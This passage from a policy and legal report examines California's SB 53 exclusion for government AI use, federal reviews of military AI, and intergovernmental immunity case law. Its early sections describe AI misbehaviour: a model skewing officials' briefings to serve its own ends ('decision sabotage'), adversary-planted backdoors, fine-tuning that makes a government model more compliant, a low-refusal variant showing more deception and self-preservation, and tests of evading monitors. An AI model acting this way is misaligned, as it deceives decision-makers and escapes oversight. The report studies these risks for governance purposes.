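Repealing the exclusion would change nothing for conventional bombing in which an officer properly reviews each target, because SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk never covered supervised conventional force. It would also change little for a subtler danger. In its February report, Anthropic considered whether a model used by many officials might shape the information reaching decision-makers to serve its own ends. Anthropic called this "decision sabotage" and thought governments accounted for most of the sabotage risk that remained outside AI companies. But a model that slowly skewed a year of briefings would rarely fit SB 53's definition, unless its conduct amounted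 to evading its user's control and led to one large disaster.

Anthropic thought decision sabotage unlikely, partly because governments adopt new technology cautiously. It assumed that no major government relied on Claude heavily enough to give the model much influence over high-stakes decisions. The company promised to reconsider if it found credible evidence that a government was relying on any such system that heavily. But it did not monitor Claude Gov's use, so it might have to learn of such reliance from the agency or the press. The blogger thezvi (2026) reports in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the August 2026 edition still listed the danger.

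Secrecy would remain a problem even if the law required an assessment. Anthropic acknowledged that its limited view of government use made realistic pre-deployment testing harder. It was particularly concerned about backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that an adversary plants in a model and that appear only in certain conditions. A developer that has never seen an agency's network may not know which conditions to test.

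The agency may also lack the information it needs to assess the model. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, has noted that companies' proprietary control of military AI raises doubts about whether the Pentagon has the data it needs to monitor performance. It also found that the military often hides from Congress and the public whether its use of AI follows the laws of war and other safeguards. In the worst case, neither the developer, which understands the model, nor the agency, which understands the operation, knows enough to assess the model's use in that operation.

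The causes can overlap. If California repealed the exclusion, the developer in the example would have to assess unsupervised cyber operations, but secrecy might limit its assessment to general scenarios. For instance, it could test whether the variant keeps an attack within a specified network without knowing which networks the agency planned to attack.

The gaps in Anthropic's account of Claude Gov do not seem to come mainly from SB 53's exclusion. The company wrote its risk report outside SB 53, and the classified setting better explains the lack of monitoring. Anthropic did not explain why the alignment of other Claude Gov versions was unknown, and lack of time may be as good an explanation as any legal rule.

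### Do tests of the commercial model fill the gap?

Developers can reasonably reply to concerns about the exclusion that they already test the underlying model and that the results hold for any customer. If the commercial model cannot help design a biological weapon even when it attempts the task, light fine-tuning to reduce refusals is unlikely to give it that ability.

Anthropic's methods support this reply. For its dangerous-capability tests, it trains a version of each production model to refuse far fewer requests, so that refusals do not hide what the model can do. It treats the results as an estimate of what a thief or skilled attacker might achieve. A government variant that refuses less should be no more capable than this worst case, unless the developer has also taught it new skills. In February 2026, Claude Gov was based on Sonnet 4.5, while Anthropic was selling the more capable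 Opus 4.6 commercially, so tests of Opus 4.6 would probably have overestimated Claude Gov's general abilities.

Training a model for government work can add skills. Anthropic advertised Claude Gov as better at interpreting cybersecurity data and at languages important to national security. These improvements may be harmless, but a test of the commercial model would not measure them.

The reply is weaker on what a model will agree to do. The consumer version of ChatGPT refused when The Intercept asked it to help prioritise targets for drone strikes, but that is poor evidence of how a version built for the military would respond. Claude Gov's test is better evidence, because it showed that fine-tuning had made the model more cooperative in ways its developer had not intended. Testing only the commercial model would have missed this.

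Anthropic found further side effects in a low-refusal version of its Opus model, which went along far more readily with instructions that described it as having already escaped with its own weights. It also scored modestly higher on deception and self-preservation, though still within the low range of recent Claude models. The company saw little sign of severe problems. Even so, SB 53 covers models that evade control, and a test of the ordinary version would not have shown these changes.

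An agency may also connect the model to tools the developer never tested it with. A model that finds software flaws in a laboratory exercise becomes more dangerous if it has access to a secret stockpile of working attacks and permission to use them. Commercial tests might measure the model's skill correctly and still underestimate the damage it could do.

Safeguards outside the model can also fail when the model is used in a different environment. Anthropic uses classifiers, separate programs that check conversations and block requests for help with biological weapons. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), these classifiers did not run from May 2025 to April 2026 on the platforms where outside contractors rated Anthropic's models. A technical setting had switched off both the blocking and the logging, and about 50,000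 people had access. Anthropic later searched the conversations and found no clearly concerning misuse. But its February report had overlooked these platforms, and in August the company raised its estimate of the earlier risk from "very low" to "low".

This happened on Anthropic's own systems, where the company could eventually find the fault and search the records. Claude Gov had no blocking and provided no records that Anthropic could see. Tests of the commercial model with its classifiers running would therefore overstate the protection on a classified network.

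A developer could close part of this gap without learning any secrets. Anthropic thinks a shorter set of checks might be enough for a new model that it fine-tunes from the same base as Opus 4.6, by similar methods and on a similar scale. It would repeat the automated audit, review the new training data and run SHADE-Arena, which tests whether a model can carry out a hidden harmful task without a monitor noticing. The published assessment of Claude Gov relied on the audit alone.

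## Who else assesses military and intelligence uses?

Several federal bodies review military and intelligence uses of AI, so a risk that SB 53 excludes may still be examined. The Pentagon reviews autonomous weapons, its lawyers check that new weapons are legal, and its test office checks that major systems work. The Commerce Department and the National Security Agency (NSA) test frontier models for dangerous capabilities if the developers agree. But no public rule requires any of these bodies to estimate the chance of mass harm from a federal agency's lawful use of a frontier model, and the government publishes little of what they find.

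### Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09. The department first issued it in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, and revised it in January 2023. It is an internal order that binds the armed forces and Pentagon staff, but outsiders cannot enforce it in court. In June 2026 President Trump ordered an update by early September, so the 2023 version may no longer be in force.

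The Department of Defense's 2023 directive, *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, requires weapons with autonomous functions to leave commanders and operators "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and to undergo realistic hardware and software testing. An autonomous weapon, one that can select and attack targets without further human input once activated, normally needs approval from senior officials before development and again before use in the field. Some defensive systems, such as supervised guns that shoot down incoming missiles, are exempt from these senior reviews. The deputy secretary of defence can also waive the reviews when the military need is urgent.

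The directive covers a language model that advises on targets only if the model is part of a weapon system. It does not apply if the model reads intelligence reports and recommends targets, and an officer picks one and sends an aircraft to bomb it. If the military builds the same model into a drone, where it points out possible targets for an operator to choose from, the drone is a semi-autonomous weapon, so the rules on design and testing apply but the two senior reviews do not. The full process applies only if the model chooses the target and the drone attacks without further human input.

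These categories depend on who formally chooses the target. An officer who approves every recommendation within seconds still counts as having selected the target, even if the model did nearly all the work. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* argues that the update should tighten the directive's definitions because it is unclear whether they work for platforms that use AI in new ways.

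The directive does not cover autonomous cyber capabilities. This is its most important limit in relation to SB 53, because it means that neither California's law nor the Pentagon's main policy on autonomy requires anyone to assess an agency's lawful, unsupervised cyber operations.

The public also cannot see the results of the reviews. In DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023), a Pentagon spokesperson said the department could not comment on the process for any particular weapon. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether a frontier model has ever gone through a review.

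The update might weaken the directive. Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth a week after Trump's order to warn that any rapid revision could endanger American and allied troops. He asked how the Pentagon would reduce the risks if the new version sped up fielding, shortened testing or limited human judgement over the use of force.

### Legal reviews of weapons

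Other Pentagon directives require a lawyer to review each new weapon. The lawyer asks whether the weapon is indiscriminate by nature, would cause unnecessary suffering, or is banned by a specific legal rule. The United States does these reviews under its own policy because it has not joined Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, the 1977 treaty that requires them. The reviews bind the department, which rarely publishes them.

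A general-purpose model is harder to review this way than a missile with a known warhead and range, because the same model might be used to draft a supply order or plan a cyberattack. The model itself is probably not a weapon, but a tool the military builds from it to attack networks could be. The Air Force has required legal reviews of cyber capabilities as well as physical weapons, so a lawyer may review some of the operations that Directive 3000.09 leaves out.

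The law of war also applies to each attack, whatever weapon the military uses. A commander's duty to avoid excessive civilian harm requires a real assessment, which for a large cyber operation might cover some of the same deaths as SB 53. But the assessment is limited to a single attack, usually stays secret, and does not cover the risk that the model might do something nobody ordered.

### Does the Pentagon test frontier models?

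The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation oversees tests of whether weapons and other major systems work in realistic conditions. Congress created the office in 1983, and federal law generally bars a major weapons programme from going into full production until it has completed such testing. The director sends Congress a report every year and publishes an unclassified version.

The law automatically requires testing only for programmes above certain cost thresholds, all of which exceed the $200 million ceiling on each of the Pentagon's July 2025 agreements with AI developers. The director can add smaller programmes but does not have to, so a frontier model could reach millions of users without the kind of test that a new fighter aircraft must pass.

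The office also has fewer people. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered it to cut its staff to 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior leader. Heidy Khlaaf, the AI Now Institute scientist who criticised the companies' role in forecasting their own risks, told DefenseScoop that halving the office signalled faster adoption of AI without the checks that the military has used since the 1980s.

For its article *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead*, DefenseScoop asked the Pentagon whether it had vetted the four companies' models before making the 2025 awards. An official replied that the department would assess "both the opportunities and risks" during prototyping and was using "risk management practices throughout the technology lifecycle", but declined to elaborate.

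Khlaaf was not satisfied, saying that proper testing usually takes much longer than the Pentagon had taken to make these awards, and that published results suggested the commercial models would not meet normal standards for critical military work. She argued that even experiments carry risks. If the military fine-tunes a model on secret data, an attacker may be able to extract that data from the model's answers. An adversary might also have planted a backdoor in the model. Routine office work is not necessarily safe either, because small errors in summaries can end up in intelligence and then affect decisions about whom to attack.

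Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led the Pentagon's former AI centre, was more sympathetic to experimentation but thought the official had missed an easy chance to talk about testing. He said the military needed the companies' test results and the ability to run its own tests. Access to a model's weights would let the military do much more, but Anthropic told DefenseScoop that it did not share them.

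Khlaaf's argument from timing is indirect, since the Pentagon may have done classified tests she could not see. But government lawyers later gave her some support by arguing, in the Anthropic case, that the Pentagon cannot evaluate AI models as it would hardware. If they are right, classified testing can only partly replace the assessments that SB 53 leaves out.

Official policy has also favoured speed. Hegseth's AI strategy of 9 January 2026 set a goal of deploying the newest models within 30 days of their public release and created a board that could waive requirements not set by statute. Thirty days may be enough to repeat standard tests on an updated model, but leaves little time to study how that model behaves with an agency's own tools and data.

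In March, six Democratic senators criticised the strategy in letters to OpenAI, Amazon Web Services and xAI, published by Senator Warner's office (2026). They called it "conspicuously silent" on governance and said it disregarded legal oversight and meaningful testing. They also wrote that the Pentagon's insistence on being allowed any lawful use left companies with legal uncertainty and a risk to their reputations.

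The senators also challenged the common reply that the law of war already limits what the military can do. They wrote that the Pentagon had routinely sidelined military lawyers during lethal operations in Latin America. The law still applied to those operations, but it offers less protection if commanders act without hearing from their lawyers.

### The president's rules for national security AI

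In June 2026 President Trump replaced President Biden's 2024 rules for AI in national security. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) applies to the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and any other agency with a national security role. It binds them as a presidential order but gives nobody outside the government a right to sue.

The memorandum requires these agencies to ensure that their AI is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed". That overlaps with SB 53's provisions on models that evade their users' control, so an agency that followed the rule carefully would examine some of the same dangers.

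The details of the tests may remain secret. The Pentagon, the NSA and the director of national intelligence had 120 days, until early October, to submit standard testing methods to White House officials. The government would then publish them "where appropriate". The memorandum also called for a classified annex within 90 days.

Biden's rules came closer to SB 53's question by directing the NSA to run classified tests of whether frontier models could aid cyberattacks, and the Department of Energy to do the same for nuclear and radiological threats. NSPM-11's public text has no equivalent directive, though an executive order Trump signed three days earlier gives the NSA a new role in testing cyber capabilities.

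NSPM-11 also limits what a developer can do about a danger it discovers. Agencies must make sure, through contracts or other means, that no company can disable a model the military depends on, or materially change it without the government's approval. A developer that found a serious flaw in a government variant could warn the agency, but it could not withdraw the model on its own. The rule has a sensible purpose, since a model that stops working during a battle could cost lives. It also means the agency decides whether a risk is serious enough to stop using the model.

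The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, objected in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the memorandum "pays lip service" to constitutional rights and privacy law.

### The exemption from civilian guidance

Civilian agencies have more detailed public rules. Memorandum M-25-21, from the Office of Management and Budget, requires them to test "high-impact" AI before they use it, assess its likely effects and keep monitoring it. But the memorandum does not cover AI in national security systems, which federal law defines to include classified networks and systems used for intelligence, military command and weapons.

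The exemption depends on which system is used, so some Pentagon work still falls under the civilian rules. M-25-21 could require an assessment when staff use a model on an unclassified network to help decide who gets a job, but not when analysts use the same model on a classified network to study possible targets.

NSPM-11 ordered a separate policy for national security systems within 90 days, which should match the civilian guidance as far as possible, "to the extent appropriate". This policy could fill much of the gap, depending on how broadly its drafters read that phrase.

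### Federal testing of frontier models

The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation assesses risks closer to those SB 53 covers. The government has renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), using Trump's preferred term for AI. It runs unclassified tests of whether models pose national security risks, focusing on cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*.

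Developers take part by agreement. In May 2026 the centre signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, having already renegotiated earlier ones with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. The new agreements provide for tests before a model's release, but the centre has no power to block the release, whatever the results.

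If the centre tests only the commercial version of a model, its results have the same limits as the developer's own commercial tests when applied to a government variant. The centre may work with the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies on evaluations, but its mandate does not require it to test their variants.

The centre also receives only $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and has stopped publishing its research, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press article published by ABC News. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre to report to it informally. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House.

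Some critics fear that the White House will soften findings to please the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more money and influence. Military uses raise a further concern because the White House is also pressing agencies to adopt frontier models quickly and may not welcome evidence that one is unsafe.

### The June 2026 executive order

On 2 June Trump ordered a second kind of testing, this time with a central role for the NSA. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* directs several agencies to develop classified tests of how well AI models can carry out cyber operations. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer may then give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.

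The agencies must set up this process, but developers do not have to use it. The order says it does not authorise any mandatory licensing or approval of new models. It also does not direct the NSA to assess agencies' own use of a covered model. The NSA is a customer as well as a tester, since it had reportedly begun deploying Anthropic's Mythos that spring. Because the agency both defends networks and spies, it might welcome a finding that a model is very good at breaking into networks, even if the finding also worried it.

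The White House finished the voluntary framework in early August and kept it private. Three people familiar with the discussions told Axios that only participating companies would receive the details (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026). The Next Web reported that the government had classified the tests and the thresholds but not the framework. CBS News reported that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September (*White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026).

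There is good reason to classify some of this, because a detailed test of offensive cyber skills could show an adversary what American agencies can do or teach it how to measure its own models. The case for secrecy is much weaker for the unclassified framework, which is expected to cover matters such as confidentiality and who gets early access. Tucker (2026) reported in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* that lawmakers had attacked the administration's approach to AI as "ad-hoc".

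### Exercises and forecasts in the 2025 contracts

The July 2025 agreements require developers to do some risk assessment themselves. Under the contracts that The Intercept obtained, the companies must forecast risks from their products and take part in tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through how they would respond to an imagined event.

This work could be more useful than a laboratory test. In an exercise on a cyber operation, for example, officers might explain that a model would have access to certain networks, and the developer's engineers might add that it sometimes ignores limits on where it may go. Either group alone might have missed the danger. The contracts also give the companies briefings on military missions, which they would need for a realistic forecast.

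But companies owe these duties to a customer, the Pentagon, which can decide what to do with a forecast. A company that hopes to renew its contract also has a reason to avoid alarming conclusions. No findings from the exercises have become public, so outside experts lack the public summary they would have under SB 53.

If a forecast identifies a risk that SB 53 still covers, such as theft of a government variant, the developer knows about that risk and cannot ignore it when assessing the model for California. Secrecy may limit what the developer publishes.

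### Congress

Congress could require the assessments that a state cannot easily demand, and it has taken some steps. The defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2024 requires the Pentagon to tell the defence committees within 30 days if it changes Directive 3000.09. The next year's act requires regular reports on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons until the end of 2029. U.S. Congress' *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09* was drafted to make the Pentagon disclose waivers too. These measures help lawmakers follow how the directive works, but, like the directive, they do not cover autonomous cyber operations.

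The act for fiscal year 2026 deals with AI models more directly. Section 1533 requires the Pentagon to create a team to assess and oversee AI models and to develop a department-wide framework, due in 2027, for assessing those it uses. The framework could become the closest federal counterpart to SB 53 for military models, but its value will depend on whether it covers rare disasters as well as everyday performance. Section 1535 sets up a committee to study much more advanced AI, including the risks of adopting it.

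Lawmakers have also tried to get answers without legislation. The six senators asked the companies which models they had supplied to the Pentagon, whether anyone had trained or tested those models for lethal autonomous warfare, and what the results were. They also asked how an engineer with a security clearance could report misuse to bosses who lacked one. The letters set a deadline of 3 April but could not compel a reply. A committee can issue a subpoena or make funding depend on a report. In July 2026 a Senate panel approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), but the panel's approval alone does not make them law.

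### Different questions

The table compares the main reviews with SB 53.

| Review | Main question | Are results public? | Whom does it bind? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | Does the weapon work as intended and leave room for human judgement? | Not for particular weapons | The Pentagon |
| Legal review | Is the weapon lawful? | Rarely | The Pentagon |
| Operational testing | Does the system work in realistic conditions? | In part | The Pentagon, mainly for major programmes |
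| NSPM-11 | Is the system reliable and controllable? | Some methods may be | National security agencies |
| CAISSI testing | Could the model help with cyber, biological or chemical attacks? | Publication has stopped | Nobody, unless a developer agrees |
| June 2026 order | How capable is the model at cyber operations? | No | Federal agencies, but not developers |
| Contract exercises | What might go wrong with the product? | No | The contractor |
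| SB 53 | Could the model contribute to mass harm in one of the listed ways? | In summary | Large frontier developers, except for excluded risks |

A system can do well on most of these tests and still pose a catastrophic risk. Suppose a model for cyber operations stays inside its assigned network in 999 of 1,000 trials. A tester might reasonably call it reliable, and a lawyer might approve its use against a military target. But if the one failure could shut down hospitals across a region, the main issue under SB 53 would be the possible deaths, provided the risk was foreseeable and material and the exclusion did not apply.

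CAISI and the NSA assess dangerous capabilities, which is closer to what SB 53 addresses. They can establish that a model can cause great harm, but how likely it is to do so also depends on its safeguards, its access to other systems and the orders it receives. For a government variant, the agency using it controls most of these factors.

Deaths also matter under the law of war, but a commander may lawfully accept some expected civilian deaths if the military advantage is great enough, and the deaths of enemy soldiers do not count as civilian harm. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk makes no allowance for military advantage and does not distinguish soldiers from civilians. Without the exclusion, a developer might have to report a successful attack on an enemy base as a catastrophe, so lawmakers had a fair reason to want some exception for military operations. That reason is weaker for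 accidents, because a model that escapes its operators' control gives the military no advantage to weigh against the deaths.

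## How far may a state regulate companies that work for the federal government?

A state can usually apply its general laws to a company that works for the federal government, even if the government ends up paying more. It cannot regulate the federal government itself or treat federal contractors worse than other companies. Judges disagree about whether a state may enforce a law that formally applies only to private companies but in practice stops a federal agency from carrying out its decisions. These limits come from intergovernmental immunity, a doctrine courts have built from a single clause of the Constitution. They matter for SB 53 because some of the developers it regulates sell to federal agencies.

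### From the Supremacy Clause to a two-part test

The Supremacy Clause in Article VI of the Constitution makes federal law "the supreme Law of the Land", even when state law conflicts with it. The clause does not mention contractors or taxes, so courts have had to decide how it applies to them.

The case law begins with *McCulloch v. Maryland* (1819), in which the U.S. Supreme Court struck down a Maryland tax that applied only to the Bank of the United States, which Congress had created. Chief Justice John Marshall reasoned that the power to tax involves the power to destroy, so a state that could tax a federal institution could put it out of business. Unlike a state's residents, the federal government cannot vote against state legislators who tax it too heavily. Marshall concluded that states may not "retard, impede, burden, or in any manner control" the carrying out of federal laws.

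A century later, in *Johnson v. Maryland* (1920), the Court held that Maryland could not enforce its driving licence law against a postal worker on duty. The Court reasoned that making him stop work until a state official had examined him and found him competent added a qualification to those the federal government thought sufficient. It contrasted this with general rules of conduct, such as a rule on how to turn at a street corner, which affect federal workers only indirectly. In *The GEO Group v. Newsom*, Nguyen (2022), writing for a federal appeals court, drew on this history to support the principle that a state may not dictate who performs federal work.

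For a long time the Court gave similar protection to private parties who dealt with the government. In 1928, for example, it struck down a state tax on a military contractor because it thought the tax interfered with federal powers. It changed course in *James v. Dravo Contracting* (1937), upholding a general state tax on a federal contractor. Since then, contractors have not been able to avoid a state law merely by showing that it makes federal work more expensive.

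Under the modern test for immunity, which the U.S. Supreme Court restated in *United States v. Washington* (2022), a state law is invalid if it regulates the United States directly or discriminates against the United States or those it deals with, such as contractors. Congress can allow a state to do either, but only by saying so clearly. Congress can also pass a statute that gives contractors more protection than the Constitution does. That protection is preemption rather than immunity, which applies without a statute.

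### Milk, builders and freight

Three cases from the middle of the twentieth century show how the Court treats a general state law when it reaches a government supplier.

In *Penn Dairies v. Milk Control Commission* (1943), Pennsylvania had applied its minimum milk prices to a dairy that supplied the army. The Court upheld the prices, which might make the army pay more for milk but did not forbid any federal officer to do anything. It regarded some extra cost as a normal result of two governments sharing a territory, and left Congress to remove the burden if it wished. The Court also held that suppliers "do not perform governmental functions", a phrase it repeated in *Hencely* in 2026.

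In *Leslie Miller v. Arkansas* (1956), the Court reached the opposite result. Arkansas had fined a builder for working on a federal construction project without a state licence. Federal law already required officials to choose a "responsible" bidder, using criteria much like the state's. The Court held that Arkansas could not enforce its licence requirement, because doing so would give the state's licensing board "a virtual power of review" over federal officials' decision about which bidder was responsible.

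The state also lost in *Public Utilities Commission of California v. United States* (1958). California required freight carriers to get a state agency's approval before carrying federal property at reduced rates. Federal policy was to negotiate those rates, so an official who agreed on a rate with a railway could then have to wait for California to approve it. A military officer testified that if every state did the same, the armed forces would be stuck in an "administrative morass" and never win a war.

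The Arkansas and California laws were as neutral as Pennsylvania's. Arkansas licensed builders in general, and California regulated every common carrier. But Arkansas and California each required a state body's approval for something a federal official had already decided, while Pennsylvania let the army buy from whomever it liked at a higher price.

Whether a state may regulate a federal contractor can also depend on federal procurement rules. In *Paul v. United States* (1963), the Court refused to let California enforce minimum milk prices against companies that supplied military bases. By then, federal rules required full competition and the lowest responsible bidder, and a state price floor conflicted with that requirement. The Court said that in *Penn Dairies*, federal rules had not interfered with state minimum prices.

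In the 1958 decision, the Court expressly left open whether a state may impose "safety or other requirements" on a federal contractor when no federal rule conflicts with them. It had already allowed one such requirement in *James Stewart & Co. v. Sadrakula* (1940), where state law made a federal construction contractor lay planks over beams that workers used as walkways. The planks might slightly raise the government's building costs, but they did not affect its choice of builder.

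### Liquor for the Air Force

*North Dakota v. United States* (1990) is the closest Supreme Court precedent for requiring military suppliers to report to a state. It concerned two Air Force bases, Grand Forks and Minot, where the military sold alcohol to service members and their families. The state and the federal government shared authority over both bases. In 1986 Congress told the military to buy spirits from "the most competitive source, price and other factors considered", which allowed it to buy directly from distillers and importers in other states.

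North Dakota worried that liquor from the bases would end up in the civilian market, because its price did not include the taxes and wholesale mark-ups that civilian buyers paid. The risk was real in Washington State, where regulators had found purchases so large that each person on a base would have had to drink 1,020 bottles a year to use it all up.

North Dakota relied on two rules. From 1978, everyone who brought liquor into the state had to report the amount each month. From 1986, out-of-state companies that sold directly to a base also had to label each bottle as for use only on the base.

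The labels cost three to five cents each, but a distiller also had to keep the labelled bottles separate and track them. Five companies, which together distributed Smirnoff, Jim Beam, Johnnie Walker and other well-known brands, told the military they would stop shipping to the North Dakota bases. A sixth company raised its prices by up to $20.50 a case. The federal government sued to block both rules and lost, although the justices gave different reasons.

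| Justices | Reporting rule | Labelling rule | Main reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stevens, Rehnquist, White and O'Connor | Valid | Valid | The rules bind suppliers, and the state's liquor system as a whole favours the military |
| Scalia | Valid | Valid | The Twenty-first Amendment lets a state require everyone, including the military, to buy from wholesalers in the state |
| Brennan, Marshall, Blackmun and Kennedy | Valid | Invalid | Labelling obstructs federal purchasing and singles out the military's suppliers, but reporting does neither |

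Justice John Paul Stevens found it easy to conclude that the rules did not regulate the government directly, because both applied to suppliers and not to the military. If they burdened the government too much, Congress could override them. To decide whether the rules were discriminatory, he looked at North Dakota's liquor laws as a whole. Civilian shops had to buy from wholesalers licensed by the state. The military could buy from those wholesalers too, or from out-of-state suppliers if they labelled the bottles. Stevens concluded that the system treated the military better than any other retailer.

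Justice William Brennan instead compared how the state treated suppliers. A distiller had to put special labels on bottles it sold to a military base but not on those it sold to a North Dakota wholesaler. He added that North Dakota could have labelled the wholesalers' bottles, which would have helped police tell the two supplies apart without burdening the military.

Brennan thought a neutral law could violate immunity if it "actually and substantially interferes" with a federal programme. Stevens objected that nobody could say how much interference was too much. He asked whether losing one supplier would be enough, or a price rise of $5 a case. Brennan replied that courts already make similar judgements when they decide whether a state law obstructs a federal statute.

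Justice Antonin Scalia cast the deciding vote to uphold the labelling rule, for a reason no other justice accepted. The Twenty-first Amendment, which ended Prohibition, gives states special power over liquor brought in from outside. In his view, North Dakota could have required the military to buy all its liquor in the state, so it could also let the military buy liquor elsewhere on the condition that the bottles were labelled.

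The labelling rule therefore survived by five votes to four, but no five justices agreed on the reasoning. Nguyen later held that only the result binds lower courts. A state could not safely rely on the decision to impose a special duty on military suppliers in another field, especially since the Twenty-first Amendment would not support that duty.

The reporting rule is a stronger precedent because all nine justices upheld it. Brennan's group did so without relying on the Twenty-first Amendment. They reasoned that the rule applied to everyone who brought liquor into the state, whoever the customer was, and that no evidence showed it had ever made a supplier refuse an order or raise a price. That reasoning could apply to a reporting rule for almost any product.

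The North Dakota ruling might not apply to every kind of report. An enemy could learn very little from a monthly count of bottles. Stevens wrote that the Court should defer to military leaders on "military discipline and military operations", but not on civilian commercial matters such as buying liquor. A state that demanded details of how a weapon or intelligence system works would face a harder case than North Dakota did, even if it asked every company for the same information.

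### Discrimination at Hanford

The law in the 2022 *Washington* case failed the other half of the test. The federal government worked on nuclear weapons at the Hanford site in Washington State during the Second World War, according to NAAG's *Supreme Court Report* (2022). Private contractors now clean up the site for the government. In 2018 the state made it easier for these contractors' employees to qualify for workers' compensation, but not for workers elsewhere.

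The Court unanimously struck the law down because it singled out the federal government for worse treatment. The law applied only to people who worked at Hanford "directly or indirectly, for the United States", and the federal government bore costs that comparable state and private employers did not. Washington relied on a federal statute that lets states apply workers' compensation laws on federal land, but the Court held that the statute did not "clearly and unambiguously" allow a state to discriminate, according to Willamette Law Online's *United States v. Washington* (2022).

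The state's mistake was to limit the benefit to federal contract workers. If it had extended the benefit to everyone doing similar work, the federal government would probably have had to accept the extra cost.

A state can treat federal contractors differently from other companies without treating them worse. In an earlier case also called *Washington v. United States* (1983), the state normally taxed landowners on building materials. It could not tax the federal government as a landowner, so it taxed the government's building contractors instead, at a slightly lower rate. The Court upheld the tax because the government was no worse off than a private landowner. The Court warned that it might rule differently if a state put one kind of tax on federal contractors and an entirely different kind on everyone else, because a court could not easily compare the two.

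A state discriminates against the federal government or its contractors only if it treats someone else better. The rule against discrimination therefore does not forbid exemptions that favour federal work, such as SB 53's carve-outs.

### Bans on immigration detention

Lower courts have recently considered the doctrine in disputes over private immigration detention. The federal agency Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) pays companies such as GEO Group and CoreCivic to hold people while it decides whether to deport them. Several states have tried to end private detention or change how the companies run it.

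California banned private detention centres in 2019, with a grace period for existing contracts. ICE relied almost entirely on these centres in the state. Another agency occupied the one building ICE owned there, and local governments could offer only 220 beds. GEO and the federal government sued, and in 2022 an en banc panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, ruled 8–3 that they were likely to win.

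Nguyen wrote that the ban gave California the power of review that the Court had denied Arkansas in the builder's case. If a state cannot require ICE's contractors to hold a state licence, she reasoned, it cannot forbid ICE to hire any of them. She did not think it mattered that the law was addressed to private companies. She accepted that states can impose many rules on contractors that they cannot impose on the government, but she distinguished rules that raise the government's costs from rules that control its operations.

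Chief Judge Mary Murguia dissented. She admitted that the ban substantially interfered with important federal work and that perhaps the doctrine should cover it. But she thought the Supreme Court had settled the matter that summer in the Hanford case, when it said immunity bars only direct regulation and discrimination. In her view, a law that binds contractors does not regulate the government directly, whatever its effects. The majority had the better reply on that point, because Hanford was about discrimination and the Court had no need to decide what counts as direct regulation.

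A 2021 New Jersey law led to a similar dispute. It barred the state, its local governments and private companies from making or renewing contracts to hold people for civil immigration violations. CoreCivic wanted to renew its contract for a detention centre in Elizabeth, and the Third Circuit ruled 2–1 for the company in *CoreCivic, Inc. v. Governor of New Jersey* (2025).

Judge Stephanos Bibas wrote that courts should look at what a law does, even if its text names only private parties. Only the federal government buys immigration detention, so banning companies from selling it has the same effect as banning the government from buying it. He added that the law would substantially interfere with ICE's work, because the nearest alternative was more than 250 miles away in Pennsylvania.

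Bibas also worried about the armed forces. At oral argument, New Jersey conceded that on its theory all fifty states could ban companies from building weapons for the military. Judge Thomas Ambro, who dissented, thought Congress could deal with such laws through preemption, since it can override a state ban whenever it wants. He called a "functional direct regulation" a contradiction in terms. He also noted that the federal government's lawyer could not say where a burden on a contractor becomes a ban.

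Ambro's best example was the liquor case, where Stevens had upheld the labels even though five suppliers stopped shipping to the bases. The comparison is imperfect because the bases could still buy liquor from other suppliers, which had told North Dakota they would comply. New Jersey left ICE with no private company it could hire in the state.

The Third Circuit limited its holding to bans in markets where the federal government is the only possible customer and the service carries out a core federal power. It did not decide whether a state may set neutral conditions on a contractor's work.

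A state has more freedom over its own staff and buildings than over federal contractors. In *McHenry County v. Raoul* (2022), the Seventh Circuit upheld an Illinois law that barred state and local agencies from housing immigration detainees for the federal government. The law applied only to Illinois's own public bodies, and ICE could still hire private companies. The federal government has since invoked intergovernmental immunity to challenge other local decisions not to help it. In a case before the U.S. District Court for the District of New Jersey (2026), it argued that "sanctuary policies" in Newark, Hoboken, Jersey City and Paterson violated the doctrine, and the cities moved to dismiss.

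### Wages at a detention centre

The Ninth Circuit reached a different result when a state regulated how a contractor treated its workers. At a detention centre in Tacoma, Washington, GEO paid detainees $1 a day to cook, clean and do laundry. Nearly a hundred of them worked in the kitchen each day, alongside thirteen full-time employees from outside. The detainees and the state sued under Washington's minimum wage law. The detainees won about $17.3 million in back pay, and the state won $5.9 million.

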